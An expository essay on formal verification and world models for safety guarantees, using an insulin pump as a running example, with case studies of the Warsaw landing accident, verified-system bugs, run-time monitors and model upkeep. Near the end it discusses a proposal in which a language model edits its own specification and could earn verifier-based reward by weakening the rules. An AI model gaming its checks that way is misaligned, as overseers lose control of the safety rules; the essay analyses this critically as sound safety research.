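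The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers and reversers did not start to work until the left one registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed the forces, partly from his own estimates. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes, and each main gear needed a load of 6.3 tonnes to compress, or at least 12.6 tonnes for both. When the nose wheel came down, at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes and left only 9.3 tonnes for the wheels. Even with level wings, the two gears couldn't both have compressed until about four seconds later. The spoilers would have put more weight on the wheels, but they couldn't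 rise until the wheels were already carrying enough weight.

The spoilers' second test for being on the ground was wheel speed. But the runway was flooded, the tyres were worn and the wheels carried little weight, so they slid over the water without spinning up. Both tests therefore failed partly because there was too little weight on the wheels, much as two glucose sensors on the same arm can fail together.

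If a world model had stated that an aircraft on the runway always compresses its landing gear or spins its wheels, a verifier could have proved that the spoilers rise after every landing. The model would have lacked variables for the wings' lift and for water on the runway. It would also have needed a limit on landing speed. Leyman calculated that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed 15 extra knots, which left a margin of 8 for gusts, while Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left 3.

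He also calculated where the aircraft would have stopped if one thing had been different:

| Change | Distance from the start of the runway |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Tailwind no stronger than the 10-knot limit | 2,955 m |
| Logic that needs only one main gear and the nose gear on the ground | 2,745 m |
| Airspeed no more than 20 knots above normal | 2,700 m |
| No sliding on water, which also removes the braking delay | About 2,350 m |

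Better logic would have stopped the aircraft 55 metres before the end of the runway, a slim margin for a calculation with estimated inputs. (Leyman's text gives 2,510 metres for this change, but in his table that figure also assumes no sliding on water.) Leyman thinks it is pointless to single out one cause. The Main Commission primarily blames the crew's decisions, but says the design also limited what the crew could do.

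The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override is also dangerous, because reverse thrust in flight can crash an aircraft. Leyman heard informally that Airbus had since changed the logic to remove some of the wings' lift immediately on touchdown. This puts weight on the wheels sooner while still letting the crew abandon the landing.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

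Fonseca and colleagues studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which came with a computer-checked proof. These programs keep copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent when a server crashes or a message is lost. The team read the code, tested it with simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
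|---|---|---|
| The "shim layer", which connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| The verification tools | 3 | An incompatible library could make IronFleet's tool approve an incorrect program |
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require each request to take effect only once |
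| The protocols themselves | 0 | – |

One of Chapar's bugs arose at the boundary between its algorithm and the network. The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers used a type of connection that can deliver a message twice. In the team's test, one user replaced an old text with a question and another user answered it. The network then delivered the old text again and the server restored it, so a third user could see the answer but not the question.

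The memory bug is harder to classify. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of stack memory while listing the missing entries, and crashed. The function that crashed came from verified code, but Fonseca and colleagues count the bug under the shim layer because the proof covered what the function computes, not how much memory it needs.

The team demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests. The proof still succeeded. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property, and they added a comment to the code saying so. A programmer who used IronFleet for bank transfers without reading that comment might assume that a repeated request could not move the money twice.

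The proofs worked where they applied. In a study that took more than eight months, the team searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have had many. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim-layer bugs. But three prototypes are a small sample. In the mailing-list thread *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that verified systems need comparing with systems checked by other techniques, to find out which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The study can't show that.

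The bugs were also concentrated in the interface between verified and unverified parts, which is typically a few hundred lines long. The team's test kit for this interface detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but the team designed it after finding them, so it would probably catch a smaller share of new ones. For the insulin controller, the equivalent places to test would be the sensor's messages, the pump's commands and the clock.

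### How quickly small errors add up

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, a proof over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the highest chance of a model error at each step. The table sets ε to 0.001 and adds a second bound, 1 − nε.

| Steps | (1 − ε)ⁿ | 1 − nε |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0% |

The first bound assumes that, if the model has been right at every earlier step, its chance of being wrong at the next step is at most ε. The chance that it is right at all n steps is the product of its chances of being right at each step, given that it was right at all the earlier ones. Each of these factors is at least 1 − ε, so the product is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The steps don't have to be independent.

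An average error rate doesn't guarantee this. If a pump's clock jumps exactly once in every 1,000 hours, at an unpredictable moment, the chance of a jump in any given hour is 0.001, but the pump never gets through its first 1,000 hours without one. The first bound would give at least a 36.8% chance of no jump in that time. An analyst who knows only the average rate has to use 1 − nε, which subtracts the sum of the error chances from 1 and correctly falls to zero at 1,000 steps.

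Errors can also cluster in particular patients. If the model is always wrong about one patient in 1,000 and always right about the rest, 99.9% of patients never meet an error, however long they use the pump. Both bounds are then too pessimistic for the group as a whole, but the proof gives no assurance to the patient the model is wrong about.

The specification usually allows some risk, and doubt about the model adds to it. In the model that separates comfortable from borderline patients, the risk of severe low blood sugar within 24 hours was at most 0.64%. With an ε of 0.001 per hour, the limit the analyst can defend rises to about 3%. Keeping it within 1% would require an ε of at most about 0.00015 per hour, or one error in 6,700 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 20,000 independent hours of data with no errors.

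These bounds treat every error as a disaster, although many are harmless. An interval model is wrong less often, but its ranges make the verifier's calculated risk higher.

A bigger problem is that a single ε averages over very different conditions. The aircraft in the Warsaw accident had completed about 6,700 flights. If its test for "on the ground" had worked every time, an analyst could have concluded with 95% confidence that the test failed on fewer than 0.05% of landings. That figure would have been useless for a fast landing on a flooded runway, where the test was very likely to fail.

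### Controllers that seek out errors

Designers usually choose a controller because it does well in the model, which can favour controllers that the model overrates. Suppose 100 dosing plans all have a true daily risk of 1%. The model's estimates are right on average, but each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The plan with the lowest estimate will typically appear to have a risk of about 0.25%, so a designer who picks it will underestimate its risk by a factor of about four.

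The controller can also move into situations where the model has little data. Suppose a glucose model underestimates how long very large doses keep working. The old controller gave such a dose about once in 1,000 hours, so an analyst measured an ε of 0.001. Designers then train a new controller to keep average glucose low. In the model, a large dose at dinner seems to work well because it wears off by bedtime, so the new controller gives one every evening. The model is now wrong every night while the patient is asleep.

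Neither problem requires the controller to have intentions. A more capable optimiser will search more plans and find more of the errors. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, and advise assuming that conditions will change.

One defence is for the verifier to check the controller against ranges instead of single values, so that errors within those ranges can't help the controller pass. Designers can forbid doses larger than those in the data, and clinicians can measure ε again with the finished controller running under supervision. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because this relieves the pressure to optimise further. A controller that has to keep glucose in the target range for 70% of the day gains nothing by taking risks to raise that figure, unless its designers reward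 it for doing so.

### Missing rules and missing data

Some critics think world models of this kind can't support strong guarantees. For a guarantee to hold, people must know enough about the relevant part of the world, check that the model matches it, and state what counts as harm. A verifier must also be able to determine whether the system meets the specification. Critics have disputed each of these premises.

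For much of biology and nearly all of social life, nobody has a complete set of rules or could measure enough to start the calculation. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell that other scientists had stripped down to very few genes. A human body has trillions of far more complicated cells. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have nevertheless proposed that DNA-making machines should require proof that the DNA is safe for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, responds that this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

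Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This works well for narrow questions. An insulin model doesn't have to simulate cells if it has a reliable range for the effect of one unit, and the sensor provides fresh data every few minutes. Proving that a DNA machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens would require no model of the human body. That guarantee is much weaker than "safe for humans" because it wouldn't cover new pathogens.

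The reply works less well for a general AI system. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private message, a political speech or a set of laboratory instructions. A world model that allowed for every possible use would classify almost any answer as potentially harmful, so the verifier would approve hardly anything.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a dangerous system only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover everything the system might do. The system's knowledge might also be spread through a neural network in a form that no expert can check.

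### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly to the three-part scheme of world model, specification and verifier. He says that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

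This objection applies fully to narrow models. The insulin proof moves the difficulty from the controller to statements about patients, and the cyclist shows that those statements can be false. But moving a difficulty can make it easier to deal with. In the verified servers, it moved to a few hundred lines that testers could focus on. Threat modelling and proof also work together, since the hazards that experts list with STPA can go straight into the model and the specification. A general AI system, though, may have no short list of assumptions to inspect.

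Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools, and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant. For a pump, designers can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the network unverified and proving the safety of a small program that checks each dose. Hatfield-Dodds still wants formal verification as one part of a varied portfolio.

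### Impossibility claims

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly general AI system infallibly, completely and tractably. The preprint relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out an algorithm that decides, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. (The exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none has.) The argument needs strong assumptions:

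- The verifier must give a correct answer for every program, including ones that nobody designed to be verifiable.
- The system can run any computation, on inputs of unlimited size.
- For the claim about lasting safety, the system can also rewrite itself without limit.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that considering only finite machines does not avoid the problem, because by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no algorithm can confirm every statement that is true in all finite structures. This theorem, too, concerns all finite structures at once, not one particular system. He accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checkable in principle, though perhaps not in a reasonable time, and that narrow systems can have lasting certificates.

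None of this undermines the insulin proof, which covers one controller in a model with a few states over 24 steps. Even for general AI, the theorem permits a verifier that sometimes can't reach a result and treats the system as unsafe when that happens. Gumbau Mezquita counts such methods as sacrifices because they give up generality, speed or exactness. A pump manufacturer can easily accept that loss, but a company whose AI system rewrites itself might find that the verifier rejects most of the useful changes.

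*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) claims that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind quickly, but engineers routinely solve large ones that have a helpful structure. So the result doesn't show that a particular pump is too hard to verify.

Young also argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. This affects narrow systems less, because clinicians can define severe low blood sugar without defining harm. They may still forget another injury that the pump can cause. Young instead proposes a safety limit that hardware enforces whatever the software does. A pump could have a mechanism that can't deliver more than two units an hour. The manufacturer would still need to know that this rate is safe for the patient,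 which it may not be during a long bike ride.

### Beliefs about the world

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that all safety methods rely on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. Anyone who relies on a clinical trial, for instance, assumes that future patients will live much as its participants did.

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects proofs merely because they rest on assumptions, but different methods are vulnerable to different mistakes. A trial with 200 patients would probably include hot days and bike rides that no expert had mentioned. It could easily miss a combination of events that harms one patient in 10,000, whereas a verifier would find that combination if the model had the right variables.

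## Keeping models and specifications current

After a pump goes on sale, patients take up new sports, the manufacturer changes the sensor's adhesive, and clinicians revise their view of which episodes count as severe. A proof from the time of approval doesn't cover these changes. Somebody has to notice that the world model or the specification is out of date, then revise it without losing what the experts have already checked.

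### Checking each step against the model

A *run-time monitor* is a program that compares live observations with the model's assumptions and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback when they disagree. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives monitors from the same hybrid model that engineers have proved safe. The proof establishes that every run of the model from a safe starting state stays safe. The monitor tests whether some run of the model leads from one observation to the next. If so, the proof covers the new state too. Solving differential equations in every control cycle would be slow, so a theorem prover reduces the test to plain arithmetic in advance.

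Their running example is a water tank with level *x* and maximum *m*. The controller sets the net inflow *f* and runs again within ε seconds. The model allows any inflow that satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

so the tank can't overflow before the controller's next turn. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the controller runs every 2 seconds, and the level is 9 litres. The largest inflow allowed is then 0.5 litres per second. Mitsch and Platzer use three monitors:

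| Monitor | What it tests | Example at 9 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the model allows the command | An inflow of 0.8 would bring the level to 10.6, so the monitor blocks it |
| Prediction monitor | Whether the command stays safe if reality differs from the model by a stated amount | An inflow of 0.45 gives 9.9 in the model, but 10.1 if another 0.1 litres per second leaks in, so the monitor blocks it |
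| Model monitor | Whether the model can explain what has just happened | After 2 seconds at 0.3, the level should be 9.6. If it is 9.7, water is coming from somewhere the model doesn't include |

A monitor that only compared the water level with 10 litres would not raise the alarm until the tank was overflowing, and one that checked only the controller would miss the unexplained water.

Real sensors are never exact, so a monitor without tolerance would trigger the fallback constantly. Engineers can include the expected error in the model. If the level sensor can be wrong by 0.2 litres, the largest safe inflow at a reading of 9 litres falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Mitsch and Platzer add that frequent violations are a sign that the model needs revising.

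The resulting formulas for checking the controller's commands are small, with between 78 and 163 arithmetic and logical operators for two car controllers and a ground robot. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the proof to the program that runs on the machine and tried it on robot hardware. The proof does not show that the physical model matches the real system, so the monitors check this while the robot runs.

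### When the fallback comes too late

The fallback is safe only if the real system stays within a known distance of the model. If there were no limit on how much water could enter the tank between two readings, no action at the second reading could guarantee safety.

It also matters whether the controller has already acted. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) treats a violation as recoverable if the action that caused it has had no permanent physical effect, for instance because the command hasn't yet reached the machinery. An insulin pump can cancel a five-unit dose before delivering it, but once the insulin is under the skin, suspending the pump only prevents the next dose.

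*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a faulty model in which the controller takes an unsafe action because it relies on an assumption about its surroundings. The monitor detects only afterwards that the assumption is false. An insulin controller that doses for dinner on the assumption that the patient will eat has the same problem. An hour later, the monitor can report that glucose isn't rising as predicted, but by then the patient needs sugar. The paper also describes a faulty model whose fallback could make a vehicle brake for no reason.

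### Detecting gradual change

Checking single steps works well when the model rules out certain outcomes. But much of the insulin model consists of probabilities. If the model gives a comfortable patient a probability of up to 0.05 of becoming borderline in an hour, seeing this happen once doesn't contradict it. It takes many observations to show that the probability has changed.

A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each day, software measures how far glucose fell below the model's prediction, in standard deviations of the usual daily error. It subtracts 0.5, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Suppose the alarm threshold is 4 and the errors on five days are 1.5, 0.2, 1.9, 1.4 and 1.6. The daily totals are 1.0, 0.7, 2.1, 3.0 and 4.1, so the alarm sounds on the fifth day even though no single error is extreme.

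The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. The table gives approximate averages for one patient, assuming that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Threshold | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Days to detect a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 930 | 10 | 38 |

With a threshold of 4, a manufacturer that monitors 1,000 patients would get about three false alarms a day, even though that threshold looks reasonable for one patient. If nobody has time to investigate them, real alarms will go unread too. Averaging the errors of 100 patients makes a change that affects all of them, such as a bad batch of sensors, much easier to detect. But it also hides a change in a single patient, such as one who has taken up cycling, so the manufacturer needs to check individual patients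 as well as the average.

Counting severe episodes would take too long. At a risk of 0.6% a day, a patient has about two episodes a year, and the risk could double without anyone noticing for years. Prediction errors are a better early sign because they occur every day.

### What monitors miss

No sensor monitors some of the assumptions in the proof. For example, somebody has to ask the patient about the clinicians' condition "not within two weeks of stopping steroids". But the limit of three hours of exercise a day is easy to monitor if the patient wears a heart-rate sensor.

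A good controller can also hide the change. If a patient becomes more sensitive to insulin, the controller responds to falling glucose by giving less, so average glucose may stay the same. Software that tracks only glucose can therefore miss the change, and needs to compare each reading with the model's prediction for the doses given. The monitor may still depend on the same sensor as the controller, so when a child sleeps on the sensor, both receive the same false reading.

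Single-step checks and drift detection cannot test conditions that haven't occurred yet. A monitor on the Warsaw aircraft's landing logic might have detected no problem before the day of the accident.

Data also can't show that the specification is out of date. If clinicians decide that episodes should count as severe at a higher glucose level, the readings will still match the model's predictions. Similarly, when the law changes, a benefits program written in Catala goes on correctly calculating entitlements under the old law until somebody edits it. Specifications therefore need reviews on fixed dates and a named person who follows incident reports and changes in guidance and law.

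### From an alarm to a new proof

Suppose the drift alarm goes off for many patients in May. The manufacturer first has to find the cause, because it determines the right response. If a batch of sensors is bad, the manufacturer should recall it and leave the model unchanged. If the patients have started cycling to work, the manufacturer should update the model's numbers or add a variable. During the investigation, it can tell clinicians that the old proof may no longer hold and tighten the dose limit.

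Suppose the cause is cycling, and new data show that a comfortable patient can become borderline with probability up to 0.1 an hour instead of 0.05. After the analyst changes the number, the clinicians need to see the changed statement, the evidence for it, and some days on which the old and new models give different answers, but they don't need to reread the whole model. The analyst should also rerun every case the experts have already judged. If a night they called unacceptable in January is acceptable under the new text, either the text is wrong or the experts have changed their minds.

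The verifier then recalculates the risk. In the model with comfortable and borderline patients, the worst case rises from 0.64% to about 1.2%, so the controller fails verification and its designers have to change it too. After a new proof succeeds, the manufacturer releases the update. Some pumps will stay on the old version for months, and their users need a warning or a stricter limit until they are updated.

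Many changes to a model don't require a new safety proof. The existing proof covers every behaviour the original model allows, so it still holds if the revised model allows only some of those behaviours.

| Change | What happens to the proof |
|---|---|
| Better data lower the limit for becoming borderline from 0.05 to 0.04 | It still holds, because the old model already covered every value up to 0.05 |
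| New data raise the limit to 0.1 | The analyst has to redo it |
| Clinicians tighten the risk limit from 1% to 0.7% | The old result of 0.64% is still good enough |
| Clinicians change the definition of "severe" | The analyst has to redo it, with new probabilities from the experts |
| The model gains a variable for the insulin's temperature | The analyst has to redo it, unless somebody proves that the old model is a sound abstraction of the new one |

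Controllers follow the same principle. Mitsch and Platzer point out that the tank stays safe if the controller uses only half the permitted inflow or runs more often than every ε seconds, but not if it runs less often. At 9 litres with an inflow of 0.5, a gap of 3 seconds instead of 2 brings the level to 10.5 litres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes a logic in which engineers can prove that every state one program can reach is also reachable by another. They can then carry an old safety result over to a new version without starting again.

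However, "more cautious" has to mean more cautious about the property in question. Halving every insulin dose protects against low blood sugar but may break a rule about high blood sugar. A narrower model can also make a rule vacuous, for instance if sensor failures have been removed from the model. Analysts should therefore rerun the vacuity checks even when they don't have to rerun the proof.

### Legal duties in power grids and nuclear plants

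Power engineers have had to keep their models current for years. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the grid, and those with the prefix MOD cover models. Under MOD-026-1 and MOD-027-1, the owner of a large generator must verify the models of its voltage and speed controls every ten years. If the owner changes the voltage controls in a way that alters their response, it has 180 days to supply revised data or a plan for a new test. MOD-033 requires regional planners to compare the model of the whole system with recorded behaviour at least every 24 months. The planners write their own guidelines for how large a difference is unacceptable, so the people who judge whether a model is adequate are also the ones who must do the extra work if it fails.

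These duties were developed for large rotating machines, so the standards fit solar plants, wind plants and batteries poorly. Such plants connect to the grid through inverters, whose behaviour during a fault depends mostly on software settings. In August 2016, a wildfire in California caused faults on transmission lines, and the grid lost about 1,200 megawatts of solar power. Some inverters had miscalculated the grid's frequency, and others stopped producing power because the voltage left their permitted range. Planners' models did not include this behaviour.

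In response to this and later events, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 901 in October 2023, directing NERC to write standards for these plants. Standards on performance and recording equipment were due in November 2024, those on data sharing and model validation in November 2025, and those on planning and operational studies in November 2026. FERC wants all of them in force before 2030. If that happens, the full set will take effect more than 13 years after the fire, although engineers identified the error within a year of it.

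Nuclear plants use *probabilistic safety assessment*, which combines failure rates for pumps and valves with error rates for staff to estimate how often an accident could damage the reactor core. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls such an assessment "living" if the operator updates it as the plant changes and documents it so that each part can be traced to plant information or to an analyst's stated assumption. In the United States, operators with the type of licence used for newer reactors must upgrade their assessments every four years until the plant closes permanently.

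The American industry standard for these assessments separates maintenance, such as entering a new failure rate for a valve, from upgrades, which need a new peer review. An upgrade is a new method or a change of scope that affects the important accident sequences. Makers of insulin pumps could use the same division, so that clinicians spend their time on new variables and changed rules rather than routine updates to numbers within a range they have already approved.

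A duty to update doesn't ensure that anyone acts on unwelcome findings. In 2008, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant's design assumed 5.7 metres. The company commissioned further study and in 2009 raised the assumption only to 6.1 metres. In March 2011, waves of about 14 metres flooded the site. The operator had known about the higher estimate, much as western American utilities had known about most of their model's errors before the 1996 blackout.

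### Models of software that changes every day

Software engineers change their systems far more often than nuclear operators do, so a ten-year or four-year cycle would be too slow for them. Some teams try to compare the formal model with the code after every change.

In *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020) describe their attempt at the database company MongoDB to record what the servers did during tests and check that a TLA+ specification allowed each recorded run. They started with a 345-line specification of how servers learn which writes a majority of them have copied.

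Recording the runs took the most effort. A server does many things at once, and the tracing code had to capture several variables at one instant without disturbing the locks that keep those activities apart. That alone took about a month. The specification also didn't match the code, because its writers had deliberately simplified it. It allowed only one leader at a time, whereas the real protocol briefly permits two, and it had all servers learn the number of the current election at once.

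When a recording and a specification disagree, Davis and colleagues list four possible responses:

- Fix the code.
- Keep the tests away from the situation that causes the mismatch.
- Change the specification to match the code.
- Edit the recording so that it looks as if the code had conformed.

They used all but the first. They worried that editing the recordings might hide a real bug, and that adding detail to the specification would make it too large to check. By the end they had added or changed 252 of its 345 lines. The number of states had risen from 42,034 to 371,368, and the checking time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. A clinic has the same four options when patients' records contradict its glucose model, and it can easily choose the last one without noticing when it "cleans" the data.

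Trace checking did reproduce a real fault, which the engineers already knew about. When counting a majority, the database included servers that were still copying their initial data, although those servers could still lose the new entries. Checking stopped at the mismatch, four steps into a recording, and left the other 2,683 steps unchecked.

Two engineers gave up trying to match recordings of MongoDB's database to a specification after ten weeks. They had tried five handwritten tests and one randomised test, and only one of the handwritten tests produced recordings that passed. A later account, *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025), reports that none ever matched. The engineers expected the next specification to take nearly as much work, since a model of the database's locks would share no variables with the first one. Davis would now write the specification before the code, give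 both the same structure, and resolve each mismatch as soon as it appears.

Max Hirschhorn, a colleague, succeeded on another MongoDB product by working in the opposite direction, generating tests for the code from a model. The product let mobile devices edit data offline and merged their changes later. MongoDB had just rewritten part of it in a second programming language, and the two versions had to resolve conflicts identically. Hirschhorn spent two weeks turning about 1,000 lines of merging rules into TLA+ and generated a test for each of the model's 4,913 possible runs. These tests exercised every branch of the code, compared with 21% for the handwritten tests. Checking the model also exposed a bug in the original algorithm, which could call itself forever when one user swapped two list elements while another moved one. After a change to the rules, engineers could regenerate all the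 tests automatically.

This worked partly because the merging rules always give the same result for the same input, so a test can determine the whole run. The database servers don't behave that way, because a new election can start at any time.

*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) shows that trace checking can work on a complicated system. Microsoft's framework underlies a secure ledger service. The researchers used trace checking to tie the framework's TLA+ specification to its C++ code, and made the check part of the tests run on every contribution. They found six subtle bugs in the design and code before any could affect customers.

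Amazon used a different approach for the software that stores data in its S3 service. In 2021, James Bornholt and colleagues at Amazon described small reference models, written in the same programming language as the real code and about 1% of its size. Automated tests run the same operations on the model and the real software and compare the results. Engineers also use the models in place of the real components in ordinary tests, so an outdated model soon disrupts someone's work. By then, the method had stopped 16 problems from reaching customers, and engineers without a background in formal methods had extended the models themselves.

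| Regime | Trigger | Interval | Who does the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American grid | Changed equipment, or a mismatch with recordings | Ten years for a generator's controls, two years for the whole system | Generator owners and regional planners | Models missed how solar plants respond to faults |
| Living safety assessment | Changes to the plant, new failure data | Four years for newer US reactors | The plant's operator | At Fukushima, a new tsunami estimate led to no protection in time |
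| MongoDB's trace checking | A mismatch with a test run | Every code change, as planned | Two engineers | Abandoned after ten weeks |
| Microsoft's ledger framework | A mismatch with a test run | Every code change | The code's contributors | Six bugs found |
| Amazon S3 | A difference between the model's result and the code's | Every code change | The storage engineers | 16 problems stopped |

The software teams that succeeded made upkeep part of work their engineers were already doing. This is harder in medicine, where no test fails when a model of the patient goes out of date. But a clinic could get some of the benefit by also using the glucose model to train staff or plan appointments, because people who use a model every week are likely to find its errors.

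Language models may also have reduced the work involved since MongoDB's attempt. Specula, the agent system that writes TLA+ models from code, now does in hours much of the work that took up those ten weeks. MongoDB has since tested its storage engine with generated tests, and is optimistic about having language models write the formal models once a test harness exists.

### What each version has to record

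Suppose a patient has a severe episode in June, and an investigator wants to know whether the proof should have ruled it out. She needs the exact versions of the controller, world model, specification and verifier, and evidence that the pump was running that controller. For each number in the model, she needs the range, the date, and the data or expert behind it. For each rule, she needs the sentence it came from and the name of the person who approved the translation. Records of rejected alternatives are also useful. If clinicians considered a variable for exercise in March and left it out, their reason should be on record so that nobody has to repeat the discussion.

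A database should record both when each fact became true and when somebody entered it. Suppose a new batch of sensors with larger errors went on sale on 1 March, and the manufacturer found out on 20 May. If the database stores only the current value, the manufacturer can't tell whether a proof was wrong from the start or became wrong later. With both dates, the manufacturer can list every proof made between 1 March and 20 May that relied on the old error range. HASH, the company behind Petrinaut, has built a database called hgres, which Vilkinsons describes as "multi-temporal" and "provenance-aware" and presents as a good fit for ARIA's toolkit.

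Ammann, at ARIA, proposes storing models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, so that software can query and combine them directly. People and AI agents would work on separate branches and merge them later, and the database would keep abandoned branches as a record. It could also reject changes without a valid proof, and check only what a change affects instead of the whole database.

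The advantage over ordinary version control is clearest when two changes are harmless separately but not together. In the model with comfortable and borderline patients, suppose one team raises the hourly limit for becoming borderline from 0.05 to 0.08. The worst-case risk becomes 0.97%, which is within the 1% limit. Another team, working from the original model, raises the limit for a low patient becoming severe from 0.02 to 0.03, and the worst-case risk becomes 0.94%, which also passes. With both changes, the risk is about 1.4%. A tool that merges text finds no conflict, because the teams edited different lines. Ammann wants merge conflicts to identify the violated constraint, in this case the 1% limit.

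This is a design goal for the programme's infrastructure. A false statement about patients would still pass every check if it had a valid signature and a complete history. However, good records make it much quicker to find everything that depends on that statement once somebody discovers the mistake.

### Models that update themselves

A *digital twin* is a model of one object or person that software keeps adjusting to new data. A twin of a patient might re-estimate insulin sensitivity every night. This could remove much of the delay in the revision cycle, and it would suit a quantity that changes from week to week. However, no expert would have seen the updated model before it was used the next day.

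As a safeguard, experts can approve a range instead of a single value. If the proof covers every sensitivity from 1 to 3 millimoles per litre per unit, it still holds when the twin's estimate changes from 2 to 2.6. An estimate of 3.4 would trigger the fallback and a review.

But the proof has to hold for any true sensitivity in the range, whatever the twin's estimate is. Suppose the pump's tube has a kink and delivers only half the insulin. The patient's response looks weak, so the twin lowers its estimate from 2 to 1, which is still inside the approved range. The controller therefore doubles its doses, giving six units instead of three at a reading of 11 and a target of 5. Then a parent replaces the tube. The next six units arrive in full, enough to lower glucose by 12, which puts the patient in serious danger.

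The controller's designers can avoid this by using the estimate only to choose among doses that are safe for every sensitivity in the approved range. This restriction makes the controller more cautious and loses some of the twin's benefit. If the designers also let the estimate set the safety limit, its accuracy becomes part of the domain knowledge, and someone has to show that the estimate stays accurate even when the tube is kinked.

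Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes a more ambitious system, in which an AI agent learns its own world model and a verifier checks it continuously. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. In its example, a warehouse delivery robot trained in the main corridor may find a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, although the robot has rarely been there and has never met the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until there are enough data. Delgrange also draws on *safe policy improvement*, which accepts a new way of acting only if it improves on the current one under every model that fits the data so far. Both ideas are meant to stop controllers from exploiting model errors where there are little data.

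The proposal's approach to specifications is riskier. When the robot meets a blocked corridor, a language model revises the specification, writes a new world model as a program, and sends it to the verifier. The verifier returns any counterexamples to the language model, which tries again. Delgrange describes no step at which a person reviews the new specification. A blocked corridor is a fact about the warehouse and shouldn't change how close the robot may come to a worker. Delgrange also suggests using the verifier's results as a reward for training the language model. If the model can edit the specification, it could earn that reward by weakening the rules. Delgrange acknowledges that drift in the specification can amplify errors.

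I think only the world model should be updated automatically, and only within limits that experts have approved. A system can propose a change to the specification, with the evidence that prompted it, but the people who accepted the existing rule should decide whether to change it.

### Who pays for upkeep

In the regulated industries, the operator pays to keep the model current and passes the cost on to its customers. Generator owners pay for tests of their own equipment, and a nuclear operator pays for its assessment until the plant closes. These companies have a steady income from the system they are modelling, and a regulator can penalise them for neglecting the model.

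A software company pays for this work only while it thinks the work is worthwhile. MongoDB stopped when the cost of the next specification seemed to exceed its value, a reasonable commercial decision for a database with thousands of other tests. The same calculation serves patients less well when the product is a pump, because the manufacturer earns most of its money when it sells the device, but the cost of checking the model continues for as long as anyone wears one.

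Shared tools have no obvious funder. ARIA's programme ends in 2027, and Ammann lists the maintenance, documentation and governance of its open-source toolkit among the programme's unanswered questions. A manufacturer whose proofs depend on the toolkit would need someone to fix errors in the verifier ten years later.

A regulator could give each proof an expiry date and approve an insulin pump only if its maker has set aside money for renewals. When a proof lapsed, the pump would switch to a simpler mode with lower dose limits instead of shutting down, because going without insulin is also dangerous. Those limits would need their own proof, relying on as few facts about the patient's habits as possible.
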